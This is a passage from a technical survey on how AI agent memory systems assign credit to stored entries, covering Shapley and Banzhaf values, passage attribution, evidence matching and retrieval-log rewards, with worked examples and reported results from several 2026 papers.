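where *N* is the set of all entries. With three entries, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one and 1/3 for the set of two. Entry c makes a difference to {a}, {b} and {a, b}, which gives 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3 as before.

A third form makes it easier to see how the Shapley value divides credit for a joint achievement. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, uses the "dividend" of a set, which is the part of the value that its members create together and no smaller set among them creates. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the set's members. In the example, {a, c} and {b, c} each have a dividend of 1. The full set has a dividend of −1, since having both pairs is worth no more than having one. Entry a therefore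 gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and c gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3.

### The axioms

Any number of rules could split a success among three notes. Shapley's argument for this one was that it alone satisfies a short list of requirements. In the form now usual there are four:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the value of the full set, counted from the value of the empty set.
- Symmetry: two entries that would add the same amount to every set get the same credit.
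- Null player: an entry that never changes the outcome gets 0.
- Linearity: if the value is a weighted sum over several tasks, each entry's credit is the same weighted sum of its credits on those tasks.

The article *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives Shapley's own list, which has three axioms because one of them covers both efficiency and null players.

### From dividing a payoff to valuing data

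In Shapley's setting, the players are people or firms who share a payoff. In *Data Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) treat training examples as the players. The value of a set of examples is the test score of a model trained on that set alone, and the Shapley value measures how much each example contributed to the score. In one experiment, they inspected three data sets that contained mislabeled examples, starting with the examples that had the lowest Shapley values, and found the errors sooner than with leave-one-out. On two of the three models, leave-one-out did about as well as inspecting examples at random. They stress that an example's value depends on the learning algorithm, the score and the other data.

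Leave-one-out meets all three of their conditions for an equitable valuation, though they also reject it on principle, saying that it violates them. The conditions are null player, symmetry and additivity (the linearity axiom for plain sums). Leave-one-out gives 0 to an entry that never changes anything and equal credit to interchangeable entries, and its credits add up across tasks. It lacks efficiency, as the sums of 2, 1 and 0 in the table show. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) explains that leave-one-out is one of the semivalues, a family of methods that satisfy every axiom except efficiency.

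The axiomatic argument for Shapley credit over leave-one-out depends on efficiency, the requirement that credits add up to the total gain. Wang and Jia describe it as the most disputed of the four Shapley axioms in machine learning. People who value data often need only a ranking, for example to find bad examples, and doubling every credit leaves a ranking unchanged. Efficiency seems to matter more for a training reward, because it prevents notes that are jointly necessary for a success from each receiving full credit for it.

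The method for valuing training data adapts easily to memories. Entries replace training examples, the reader replaces the learning algorithm, and the score on the later task replaces test accuracy. Testing a set of memories also takes less compute than testing a set of training data, because it requires only running the reader, not training a model.

### The cost of averaging

Computing exact Shapley values can take many runs, because the number of subsets doubles with every entry. Ten entries have 1,024 subsets, and thirty have more than a billion. The usual remedy is permutation sampling, which adds the entries one by one in a random order, records how much each one changes the outcome, and repeats this with new orderings. For *n* entries, each ordering takes about *n* runs and yields one observation per entry.

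The average of these observations is unbiased, and Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MeClear*, a method for finding harmful memories, give a bound on its error. With outcomes between 0 and 1, each observation lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of *L* such observations can stray, and adding up the failure probabilities for all *n* entries gives

$$\Pr\Big(\max_i |\hat\varphi_i - \varphi_i| \ge \varepsilon\Big) \le 2n\,e^{-L\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

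For twenty entries, an error below 0.1 and a 5 percent risk of failure, this requires

$$L \ge \frac{2}{0.1^2}\ln\frac{2\times 20}{0.05} \approx 1{,}340$$

orderings, or about 27,000 runs. That is far less than the million subsets but far too much for a coding task that takes an hour. The bound is a worst case, and smaller samples often do better. On the other hand, it covers only the error from sampling orderings. If the reader answers differently from one run to the next, that noise comes on top.

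Ghorbani and Zou save further runs by stopping an ordering once the score is close to that of the full set and giving the remaining entries a credit of 0. This suits training data, where each further example adds less, but it can go wrong with memories. If the store holds an outdated note and a later correction, and the entries before them in the ordering already suffice for the task, full evaluation might show that adding the note makes the agent fail and adding the correction makes it succeed again. The shortcut would give both entries 0.

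### Stored sentences and stored rules

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemLens*, use Shapley values to decide what an assistant keeps. Their system splits each finished session into single sentences and groups these into summaries. For a user's query *q* and a set *S* of memory units, the value function is

$$V_q(S) = \text{Score}\big(M_p(q \oplus S)\big) - \text{Score}\big(M_p(q)\big),$$

where ⊕ means putting the units into the prompt, *M<sub>p</sub>* is a small stand-in for the real reader, by default Qwen2.5-7B, and another language model scores the answers. Subtracting the score without memories means that the credits add up to the gain from having them. To limit the cost, Wei and colleagues use stratified sampling: they group the subsets by size and draw some from each group, with a sampling budget of 20 to 100. The system keeps units whose value exceeds a threshold, which the user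 can move, and later uses the values to rank search results.

The stand-in reader makes this practical, but the scores then measure a note's value to a small model. That model may need a note on something a larger model already knows, or fail to use a note that a larger model would use well. The query also comes from the interaction under evaluation, although a memory is meant to help with later ones. MemLens is a demonstration system, tested on synthetic conversations in which a simulated student learns about databases. Wei and colleagues report a better balance of quality, speed and length in those tests, but this provides little evidence about either problem.

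*Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assigns Shapley values to rules instead of sentences. Its system solves science and mathematics problems that include images. The system distills its attempts at training problems into two to four rules of advice for each category of problem, and stores worked examples separately. It then goes through the training problems again to estimate each rule's value. For every problem, the model makes one attempt with no rules, one with all the rules for the category, and others with random subsets of those rules. Each attempt scores 1 or 0. A rule's utility is its average Shapley value over the problems. At test time, utility makes up a fifth of the rule's ranking score, and similarity to the question makes up the rest.

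With four rules there are only sixteen subsets, so an exact calculation is feasible. When the system runs fewer, it counts every missing subset as a failure. In the three-entry example, skipping {b, c} and recording its value as 0 gives credits of 1/2 for a, 0 for b and 1/2 for c. This triples a's credit and eliminates b's, although the two notes are interchangeable. Averaging over many problems should even out some of this distortion.

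The measured benefit is small. With Gemini 3 Flash, ranking by utility as well as similarity raised accuracy by 0.6, 0.7 and 2.1 percentage points on three benchmarks, or about two more correct answers out of 250, two out of 262 and nine out of 432. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that random variation in the model's answers can give a nonzero value to a rule that has almost no effect.

### The Banzhaf value

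Noise is the main argument for the Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf proposed in the 1960s in a study of weighted voting. It is another semivalue, and it simply gives every subset the same weight:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

In the three-entry example, a and b each change the outcome for one of the four subsets of the other entries, and c changes it for three, so the credits are 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4. They sum to 5/4, which breaks the efficiency axiom.

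The Shapley value gives each *size* of subset the same total weight, and only one subset is empty and only one contains all the other entries. With ten entries, each of these two subsets has a weight of 1/10 in an entry's Shapley value but 1/512 in its Banzhaf value. Leave-one-out puts all its weight on one comparison. A single unlucky run can therefore distort a leave-one-out credit completely, a Shapley value somewhat, and a Banzhaf value hardly at all. Wang and Jia prove a version of this, showing that the Banzhaf value tolerates the most error in the scores of any semivalue before it might reverse the order of two clearly different data points. They also valued images from the CIFAR-10 collection in five runs that differed only in the random seed. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value, too low for either ranking to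 be useful.

Equal weights also let every run contribute to the estimate for every entry. About half of all randomly drawn subsets contain any given entry, and subtracting the average score without the entry from the average score with it gives an estimate of its Banzhaf value.

*MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) applies this to agents that manage investment portfolios and store lessons from earlier decisions. Such agents usually credit a lesson with the result of the decisions that used it. In finance, that result mostly reflects the market. Across four benchmark settings, the credit had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the performance of a portfolio that holds equal amounts of every asset, but at most 0.11 with what the lesson had changed.

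MemTrial retrieves four lessons on each date and drafts the decision eight times: once with none of them, once with all four, and once with each of the six pairs. A lesson's contribution is the average result of the four drafts that include it minus the average of the four that don't. All drafts are scored against the same market, so the market's movement cancels. Since the prices are known afterwards, the system can score drafts it never acted on, as long as its own trades would not have moved those prices. Few other tasks allow this. Using only eight of the sixteen possible subsets mixes each lesson's effect with an interaction among the other three, which raises the variance of the noise by 13 to 17 percent.

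Wu and colleagues built a test with lessons of known quality, some useful, some neutral and some misleading. After ten simulated years with lessons of moderate influence, their values had a correlation of 0.81 with true quality, compared with 0.08 for ordinary outcome credit. Before acting on its values, the system checks whether they have predicted contributions on later dates. On two of the three real-market benchmarks, the values passed this check for at most 0.6 percent of decisions. On one of these two, lessons had a detectable effect on about 85 percent of days, but their effects on past days did not predict their effects on the next. The system still did reasonably well on both because it stayed close to the equal-weight portfolio. On the third benchmark, the values passed more often, and acting on them earned slightly less than the cautious default, a difference within the margin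 of error.

### Finding duplicated errors

Yang and colleagues apply Shapley credit to memories that do harm. Suppose that two entries, *i* and *j*, contain the same mistake, and that either one is enough to mislead the reader:

$$v(S) = u(S\setminus\{i,j\}) - \Delta\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[S \text{ contains } i \text{ or } j\big], \qquad \Delta > 0.$$

Here *u* is the outcome with only the other entries, and Δ is the damage. Their theorem states that both entries then have a leave-one-out credit of 0 and a Shapley value of −Δ/2. Deleting either entry leaves the other in place, so the damage remains and the outcome does not change. In a random ordering, *i* comes before *j* half the time. Whichever comes first causes the whole loss of Δ and the second adds nothing, so each averages −Δ/2. With *r* copies of the mistake, each copy gets −Δ/*r*.

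MeClear works on the entries that the retriever has selected for a question. It estimates their Shapley values from 16 random orderings and lists the entries with values below −0.05, the most harmful first. It then tries removing the first entry, the first two, and so on, and keeps the smallest removal that produces the greatest improvement and a correct answer. It leaves the store unchanged, because an entry that misleads the reader on one question may be essential for another.

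For the evaluation, Yang and colleagues took LoCoMo questions that the agent answered correctly and injected false entries into the retrieved context. This gave 745 test cases with 1,115 false entries. A single false entry causes the error in 375 cases, either of two entries is enough to cause it in 285, and two entries cause it only in combination in 85. Recall is the share of false entries that a method places at the top of its list, and recovery is the share of cases where the agent answers correctly in two trials after the removal.

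| Cases | Leave-one-out recall (%) | MeClear recall (%) | Leave-one-out recovery (%) | MeClear recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single false entry | 68.3 | 83.2 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| Two redundant entries | 12.3 | 83.2 | 6.3 | 68.4 |
| All 745 | 38.3 | 85.9 | 56.8 | 82.3 |

On the pairs that do harm only together, MeClear reached 87.1 percent recall and 91.8 percent recovery. Its results for the separate groups average slightly less than its overall figures, by about two points for recall.

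Nearly all of the advantage in recovery comes from the redundant cases, which account for about 177 of the 190 additional recoveries. The two methods perform almost equally well with single false entries. The experimenters kept a redundant case only if the agent still failed with either false entry alone, so they selected exactly the cases in which deleting one entry cannot help. The 6.3 percent follows almost directly from that rule. The 68.4 percent is the more informative result, because the rule did not guarantee that an average over 16 orderings would identify both false entries. The practical gain depends on how often real stores contain duplicated errors, which tests with injected faults can't show.

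Sixteen orderings is a small sample. With five entries, the error bound above guarantees only that the estimates are within about 0.81 of the true values. That is too loose to be useful with a threshold of −0.05, so the only support for the method is empirical. In one example, two paraphrases gave the wrong month for a trip to Italy. Each did the same damage when added alone, but their estimated values were −0.094 and −0.219. MeClear removed both and the agent recovered, while leave-one-out removed nothing. A context of seven entries has only 128 subsets, so an exact calculation might not have needed much more computation.

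The benefit appears to come more from testing the entries in many combinations than from the particular weights in the Shapley formula. ContextCite, a passage-attribution method that also tests random subsets of the context, reached a recovery of 81.5 percent, and the difference from MeClear was within the margin of error.

MeClear would also need more work to become a training method, because it filters context for a reader but doesn't train a writer. Its values and final check depend on a judge's verdict on whether the answer is correct, which an agent in ordinary use doesn't have.

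### What the axioms leave open

Shapley credit has a reputation for fairness, and *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) links its rapid spread in data valuation to its being the only method that satisfies the axioms. The axioms determine how to divide credit once every set of memories *S* has a value *v*(*S*), but not whether those values are the right ones to use.

On the full task, where the assistant has to test and deploy, the credits are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. On a task that requires only the tests, they are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If the evaluation contains both tasks equally often, all three entries get 1/3 by linearity. Depending on the choice of tasks, entry c gets four times as much as a, the same amount, or nothing. All three divisions satisfy every axiom. The same problem arises for training data, where *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) examines how the structure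 of the validation set distorts the values. Replacing the reader with a smaller model, or the judge with a stricter one, also changes the table.

Another difficulty is that Shapley values depend on artificial subsets of the memory store. In the three-entry example, a third of the weight in each Shapley value falls on what the entry adds to an empty store, though the assistant's store held all three entries when it did the task. Some subsets also separate entries that hardly make sense apart. An entry that reads "ignore the previous note, the mode is now remote" means little without the note it corrects, yet the formula includes its effect in subsets that lack that note. Behnam adds that many of these subsets never occur in an agent's actual history, so estimating Shapley values requires experiments that a log of past sessions may be unable to replace.

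Shapley values also ignore the order in which the assistant wrote the entries. Entry b is a paraphrase of a, so a had to come first. Averaging over only the three orderings in which a precedes b gives credits of 1/3 for a, 0 for b and 2/3 for c. This seems a reasonable way to treat a writer that has repeated itself, and the credits still add up to 1, but the symmetry axiom forbids it because a and b have the same effect on every set. Shapley values consider many more sets than leave-one-out does, but they still test only the presence counterfactual and not the action counterfactual, which matters once the credit is used as the writer's reward.

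## Attributing an answer to the passages that were retrieved

Leave-one-out credit and Shapley values both require the agent to repeat the task, sometimes thousands of times. Passage attribution instead estimates how much each retrieved passage influenced an answer the reader model has already given. This takes a few extra model runs or none, which makes it attractive for training, where a system has to score many memory writes. But a passage can influence an answer without helping the agent succeed.

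### A stale note, copied faithfully

Suppose someone moves the coding assistant's deploy script from `tools/release` to `ops/deploy`. The store still holds entry c, which gives the old folder, and a later session has added entry d: "the deploy script is now in ops/deploy". When a user asks where the script is, the retriever returns both entries, and the reader answers "the deploy script is in tools/release", citing c.

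The citation is accurate because the answer came from c. Entry c also changed the answer, since without it the reader would presumably have named the new folder. But the answer is wrong and deleting c would correct it, so c's leave-one-out credit is −1. If the store lacked d, deleting c would leave the reader with no folder to name, and the credit would be 0. A method that credits passages only for being cited, or only for changing the wording, would rate c highly in both cases.

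There are other cases where citation, influence and success do not coincide. A reader model may cite a passage for information it could have supplied without it, so the passage changed nothing. A note that the user likes short replies can change every sentence of an answer without being cited or affecting whether the answer is correct.

### Asking the reader for its sources

The simplest method is to have the reader list the entries it used, as in Jia and colleagues' system, where a program checks the listed identifiers against the search results. This requires no extra model call. However, the reader may list entries that plausibly explain the answer rather than the ones that produced it.

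Jia and colleagues checked the citations against 154 deletions of single entries. The reader had cited every entry whose deletion caused a wrong answer (100 percent recall), and it invented no identifiers. Precision was 65 percent, so about a third of the cited entries could be deleted without changing the result. Deletion tests can therefore usually be limited to cited entries, but they are still needed to show which of those entries were necessary.

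Deleting whole groups of entries from a development conversation gave similar results. The cited entries made up 7.2 percent of the store, and removing them lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. Removing the 18.2 percent that searches had returned but the reader had not cited lowered accuracy by 1.9 points. Some of those uncited entries may have been able to substitute for one another, which deleting entries one at a time cannot reveal.

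Other easily obtained signals did far worse. The measured effect of deleting an entry had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether searches returned it and −0.07 with its manual importance score. But the good result for citations comes from one reader model with fixed settings, and a different reader would need its own calibration.

### Counting shared words

Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, ask the reader for nothing. They compare the words of the answer with the words of each retrieved entry *m<sub>i</sub>*:

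$$\tau_i = \frac{|\text{words}(\text{answer}) \cap \text{words}(m_i)|}{|\text{words}(m_i)|}.$$

Entry c reads "the deploy script is in the folder tools/release", which has seven different words, counting the path as one. The wrong answer above contains six of them, so c scores 0.86. Entry d also has seven different words and shares five with the answer, so it scores 0.71, although it contradicts the answer on the only point that matters. If the reader had replied only "tools/release", c would have scored 0.14, even though it had the same influence. Long entries also score low, because an answer rarely repeats most of their words.

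The score then raises the entry's importance, which moves it up in later searches:

$$w_i \leftarrow \min\!\Big(1,\; w_i + 0.3\,\frac{\tau_i}{\text{rank}_i+1}\Big).$$

The system doesn't receive a verdict on the answer, so it updates importance only when the reader was confident, meaning that the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.80. However, a reader that copies an outdated note word for word may also be very confident. The rule never lowers an entry's importance. When Anand and colleagues let importance decay, recall on questions that combine several facts fell by 4.6 to 5.9 points, because a note can go unused for many sessions before a question needs it. A separate operation handles outdated notes by retiring an entry when a newer one supersedes it.

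They also built a counterfactual score, which leaves out one retrieved entry at a time and measures how much the answer changes. On 1,905 LoCoMo questions, word overlap correlated with retrieval success at 0.447 and the counterfactual score at 0.493. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the counterfactual score took ten times as long to compute (67 milliseconds against 6.7).

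Those correlations show that scores tend to be higher when a search succeeds, but not that the scores pick out the useful entry among the five retrieved, which is what entry-level credit requires. Anand and colleagues averaged the five entries' scores before correlating them with a single yes-or-no value for the question. That value records whether the search found the evidence that the benchmark labels as relevant, not whether the reader answered correctly.

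The effect on later searches was modest. Without feedback, the top five results contained 58.8 percent of the labelled evidence. Crediting entries by word overlap added 0.42 points, which is within the margin of error. The gain rose to 1.50 points with the confidence check and a bonus that gives rarely retrieved entries more chances. Using the benchmark's reference answers for feedback, which no deployed agent could do, raised the gain to 1.84 points.

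### Removing passages at random

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures influence more directly. According to Behnam, it assigns value to the sources in a prompt by their effect on the generated text.

The method first splits the context into parts, such as sentences or memory entries. It then removes a random selection of parts, keeps the original answer fixed, and computes the probability *p* that the model would generate that same answer from what remains. After repeating this for a number of random selections, it fits a linear model to the log-odds:

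$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i,$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if part *i* is present and 0 if it is not. The weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is the attribution score of that part. The fitting procedure favours solutions in which most weights are zero, on the assumption that an answer usually depends on only a few parts. This keeps the number of removals manageable even for a long context. Each removal is also cheap, because the model only has to score an existing text and not write a new one.

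ContextCite's method is closely related to the Banzhaf value. If the same kind of model is fitted to task success instead of log-odds, with all subsets weighted equally and no preference for zeros, its weights are exactly the Banzhaf values. Like any set of fixed contributions, these weights miss joint effects. In the original three-entry example, the fitted model predicts 1/2 for a store with only c, but the true value is 0. The similarity to Banzhaf values may help explain why ContextCite identified harmful memories about as well as MeClear's Shapley values did.

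The quantity on the left-hand side matters more for training a writer, because ContextCite explains the answer the reader gave, whether or not it was correct. In the stale-note case, entry c would get a large positive weight. Entry d would probably get a negative one, because its presence makes the wrong answer less likely. A writer rewarded with these weights would learn to keep the outdated note and avoid the correction.

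### From passages to single words

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCalib*, measure influence on each token of an answer. They keep the answer *y* fixed, remove some of the memories *M* to get a reduced set *M̃*, and compute for the token at position *t*

$$d_t = \log p(y_t \mid x, M, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, \tilde M, y_{<t}),$$

where *x* is the user's question and *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> is the answer up to that point. Suppose the reader gives the word "tools" a probability of 0.60 with entry c in its context and 0.02 without it. Then *d<sub>t</sub>* is ln 30, or about 3.4. For the word "script", with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.96, it is about 0.01. Adding up these differences gives the change in the log-probability of the whole answer, so the method breaks down the influence of a memory by position.

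Cao and colleagues use this to train the reader, not the writer. Their training examples label every proposition in memory with the influence it should have: none, limited support, or control over a main conclusion. A judge model then assesses how much influence each proposition actually had. If the answer was shaped by a proposition that the reader should have ignored, the method concentrates the penalty on the tokens that the proposition made more likely. If the reader used a proposition correctly, the method rewards the corresponding tokens.

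The labels show how much influence each proposition should have, which measuring influence alone cannot, and readers often fall short of that standard. The best model in the comparison, GPT-5.6-Sol, gave every proposition the right influence in only 28.4 percent of its answers and gave at least one proposition too much in 53.3 percent. The benchmark is deliberately hard, since 84 percent of its propositions deserve no influence and many are distractors added to make it harder. Even so, a memory's influence on an answer is evidently a poor guide to whether it should have had any.

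Cao and colleagues also tried a coarser version that assigns credit to whole sentences. Their calibration score is 100 for an answer with no errors and halves with each step of excessive or insufficient influence. With the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, average scores were as follows:

| Training method | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| GRPO, same credit for every token | 67.6 |
| Sentence-level, size of influence only | 76.6 |
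| Sentence-level, size and direction | 78.2 |
| Token-level, size of influence only | 74.7 |
| Token-level, size and direction | 79.5 |

Finer localization helped only when the method tracked whether a memory made a token more or less likely. To check where the credit went, a human annotator labelled the sentences in 160 sampled cases. The credit was clearly better placed than if it had been spread evenly across tokens. Key sentences contained 34.6 percent of the tokens and received 61.9 percent of the credit, while sentences irrelevant to the memories contained 48.0 percent of the tokens and still received 24.7 percent of the credit.

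*AttriMem* (2026) uses token-level attribution to train the writer. It keeps the outcome reward and adds local rewards for memory contents based on their token-level contributions to the final answer. On questions about long dialogues, it outperformed hand-written rules, plain retrieval and other writers trained with reinforcement learning, and the advantage carried over to other benchmarks and answer models. The outcome reward is essential because token-level contributions alone don't show whether a note supports a correct answer or causes an error.

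One can also measure use from inside the model, without removing anything. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) records how strongly a model's retrieval heads, the components that pick up information from earlier text, attend to each segment of a stored record while the agent works. If the task succeeds, the system uses this attention record to decide which redundant segments it can safely shorten. If the task fails, a language model first locates the critical error, and the system then uses the attention record to guide a correction.

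### Matching the facts in an answer

Evidence matching starts with a list of facts that a correct answer to each question should contain. Each fact is tagged with the part of the conversation that introduced it. When a fact appears in the reader's answer, the writes made during that part of the conversation receive credit.

Fei and colleagues use this method to train Hy-Memory-30B-A3B. They divide conversations into chunks of about ten turns and let the writer process up to five chunks before testing the store. For a question *q*, the judge returns a number *c<sub>q</sub>*[*t*] between 0 and 1 for how fully the answer recovered the facts that chunk *t* introduced. The attributed outcome reward is the average over the set *Q<sub>t</sub>* of questions that draw on the chunk:

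$$\text{orm}[t] = \frac{1}{|Q_t|}\sum_{q\in Q_t} c_q[t].$$

The average keeps a chunk from gaining weight merely because someone wrote more questions about it. The complete score for a chunk is

$$s[t] = \sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,\text{prm}[k] + 2\,\text{orm}[t] - 0.3\,\text{pen}[t].$$

prm is the average score on short questions about a single chunk. Some are trick questions about greetings or empty praise, whose correct answer is that the store has no such record. The penalty pen rises from 0 to 1 as the store's growth exceeds an allowance set for each memory framework. Fei and colleagues set γ to 0, which reduces the first sum to prm[*t*]. They reason that fact matching already accounts for delayed effects, so passing later recall scores back to earlier chunks would only add noise.

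A chunk might have a recall score of 0.75, and the later answers might recover half of its facts. The penalty for the store's growth rises exponentially, so it is only 0.18 when growth is midway between the free allowance and the limit. The chunk's score is then 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.18, or about 1.70. GRPO compares this score with the same chunk's scores in the other seven attempts, so a single attempt can earn credit for one chunk and be penalized for another.

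Evidence matching handles the stale note sensibly. The expected fact is `ops/deploy` and the answer contains `tools/release`, so the judge gives no credit for recovering it. But the method traces the fact, not the entry that supplied it. Suppose one attempt stores nothing when the test setting first comes up and records it only when the user repeats it in a later chunk. The final answer contains the setting, so the judge credits the first chunk, even though the writer stored nothing there. An attempt that did store the setting in the first chunk gets the same credit for it, so the writer learns nothing from comparing the two. Fei and colleagues acknowledge the general point that finding a fact in an answer doesn't prove that a particular write put it there. They call their attribution "evidence-based rather than counterfactual."

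In Fei and colleagues' evaluation, the trained writer averaged 55.49 percent across four memory frameworks, compared with 54.62 percent for the much larger Claude Opus 5 in the same role. Most of that lead comes from EverMemOS, a framework not used in training, where the margin was 2.86 points. On two of the other frameworks, the margins were 0.02 and 0.01 points, which the researchers treat as ties. All the tests used a fixed fifth of each benchmark.

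We can tell little from these figures about the effect of evidence matching itself. The base model averaged 47.66 percent, but the changes that produced the final model also included a stage of learning from a larger teacher model, the single-chunk questions, the traps, the growth penalty and the comparison by chunk. Fei and colleagues ran no ablations. The most relevant one would give every chunk the same outcome score instead of tracing the facts.

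### Dividing a score among the retrieved entries

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Mem*, use a simpler rule and did test it separately. If the reader answers question *j* with a score of *s<sub>j</sub>* and the search returned the set of entries *M<sub>j</sub>*, each of those entries gets an equal part of the score. The part goes to the step at which the writer produced the entry. With *n* questions, step *t* collects

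$$N_t = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\;\sum_{m\in M_j \text{ from step } t}\frac{s_j}{n\,|M_j|}.$$

Half of the final reward follows *N<sub>t</sub>*, and the other half comes from dividing the overall score evenly among all steps. The shares always add up to the overall score, so the rule satisfies the efficiency axiom, but it doesn't satisfy the null player axiom. If the search returns a, b, c and a note that the user said good morning, and the assistant then completes its original task of testing and deploying a fix, each of the four notes gets 1/4 before the even division. Their Shapley values would be 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 and 0.

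The rule did not improve accuracy on its own. Ma and colleagues report an average score over two benchmarks of 0.627 with the plain outcome reward and 0.622 with the attributed one. The rule's clearest separate effect seems to have been shrinking the average memory from 92,400 to 60,700 tokens. Adding questions about individual chunks to the plain outcome reward gave 0.639, and the full system, which used both the questions and attribution, reached about 0.66. Attribution therefore seems to have helped mainly in combination with the questions.

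*MemBuilder* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit by type of memory instead of by entry. Its writer maintains a user profile and three searchable collections, for events, facts and procedures. After a round of questions, the system counts how many retrieved entries came from each collection and enlarges the training update for the one with the most. The count includes entries retrieved for questions that the reader got wrong. The multiplier applies whether the attempt did better or worse than the attempts it is compared with, so it strengthens both reinforcement and penalties for the most-used collection.

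Updates also complicate any rule that assigns an entry to a single step. If the writer records a fact in one session and only rewords it in a later one, crediting only the last write rewards the rewording. *Uni-Mem* (2026) therefore traces credit back through the chain of updates that produced an entry. In an ablation that added its components one at a time, this tracing improved results further after the system had already learned to direct feedback to the relevant events.

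## What an agent's own retrieval log can reveal

Any agent that searches a memory store can keep a log of which entries it retrieved for each task and how the task turned out. The method of crediting individual entries that needs the least computation uses only this log. It raises the score of every retrieved entry after a success and lowers it after a failure, so the agent never has to repeat a task or analyse an answer.

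### Averaging rewards over retrievals

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, apply this method to an agent whose entries are summaries of its earlier attempts at tasks. Each entry has a score *Q*. After a task with reward *r*, every entry that was in the context gets the update

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q).$$

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single result moves the score. With α = 0.3, an entry that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.65 after a success, then drops to 0.455 after a failure. The language model never changes. When a new task arrives, the search collects entries similar enough to it, then chooses among them by a mix of similarity and *Q*.

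Over ten passes through five sets of tasks, the agent solved an average of 79.8 percent of tasks at least once, compared with 76.0 percent for the best competing memory system. It also did 2.8 points better on new tasks when its memory store was frozen.

The scores predict success well. The success rate rose from 21.5 percent in the lowest band of scores to 88.1 percent in the highest, and the correlation was 0.861. But each score, *Q*, is a running average of success on the tasks where an entry was retrieved. If some kinds of task are easier than others, and each entry tends to be retrieved for one kind, the correlation could be high even if the entries had no effect. About 12 percent of the entries with scores above 0.9 came from failed attempts. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that instructive failures receive high scores, and give examples. An entry from a failed attempt could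 also get a high score because it was often retrieved alongside a good one. The researchers acknowledge that credit is ambiguous when a search returns several entries, and suggest Shapley methods as a possible solution.

Later systems keep the shared reward. Liao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MemQ*, add a discounted share of the score of the new entry that the task produced, and also pass credit back along chains of entries. With the discount set to zero, their update is the same as MemRL's. The full method averaged 56.2 percent on held-out tasks from five benchmarks, compared with 53.2 percent for MemRL. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Memory Agent*, use a plain average and pull it towards a starting value *v*<sub>0</sub>:

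$$v = \frac{\kappa v_0 + c}{\kappa + n},$$

where *n* is the number of retrievals, *c* the total reward on those tasks and κ the strength of the pull. With *v*<sub>0</sub> = 0.5 and κ = 2, one success in one retrieval gives a score of 0.67, and ten in ten give 0.92. This keeps a single lucky result from counting too much, but it doesn't separate an entry from the others in the same context.

### The memory-reward trap

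An entry's average reward can differ greatly from its effect. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, define the two quantities separately. The average reward when a search returns entry *i* is

$$\mu_i = \mathbb{E}[R \mid i \text{ retrieved}].$$

To define the effect, let *v*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>1</sup> be the expected reward if the system puts the entry into the context regardless of what the search returns, and *v*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>0</sup> the expected reward if it keeps the entry out. The mix of tasks and the rest of the context stay the same. The effect is then θ<sub>*i*</sub> = *v*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>1</sup> − *v*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>0</sup>, and the gap between the two quantities is

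$$\mu_i - \theta_i = \mu_i - v_i^1 + v_i^0 = a_i + v_i^0, \qquad a_i = \mu_i - v_i^1.$$

The term *v*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>0</sup> is the baseline, or how well the agent does without the entry. The term *a<sub>i</sub>* is a bias that arises because searches don't return entries at random. An entry may come up mainly on easy tasks, or mainly alongside useful entries.

Suppose the coding assistant completes 60 percent of its tasks with or without the note that the user said good morning in its context, so the note's effect is 0. Searches return the note mostly for short, casual requests, and the assistant completes 90 percent of those. The note's average reward is therefore 0.9, of which 0.6 is baseline and 0.3 is bias. Entry c, the location of the deploy script, might come up only for deployments, which succeed 70 percent of the time with it and 20 percent without it. A ranking by average reward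 puts the greeting, at 0.9, above the deploy script, at 0.7.

Yang and colleagues call this the memory-reward trap. An entry is in the trap if its effect is zero or negative but its average reward is above the baseline:

$$\theta_i \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mu_i - v_i^0 > 0.$$

The trap can reinforce itself. Each retrieval changes the greeting's score by α(μ<sub>*i*</sub> − *Q<sub>i</sub>*) on average, so the score climbs towards 0.9. As it climbs, the search returns the greeting more often, which produces more of the same misleading feedback.

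Collecting more data does not help. If the score is a plain average over *n* independent retrievals and the reward has variance σ², its expected squared error as an estimate of the effect is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat Q_i - \theta_i)^2\big] = (v_i^0 + a_i)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

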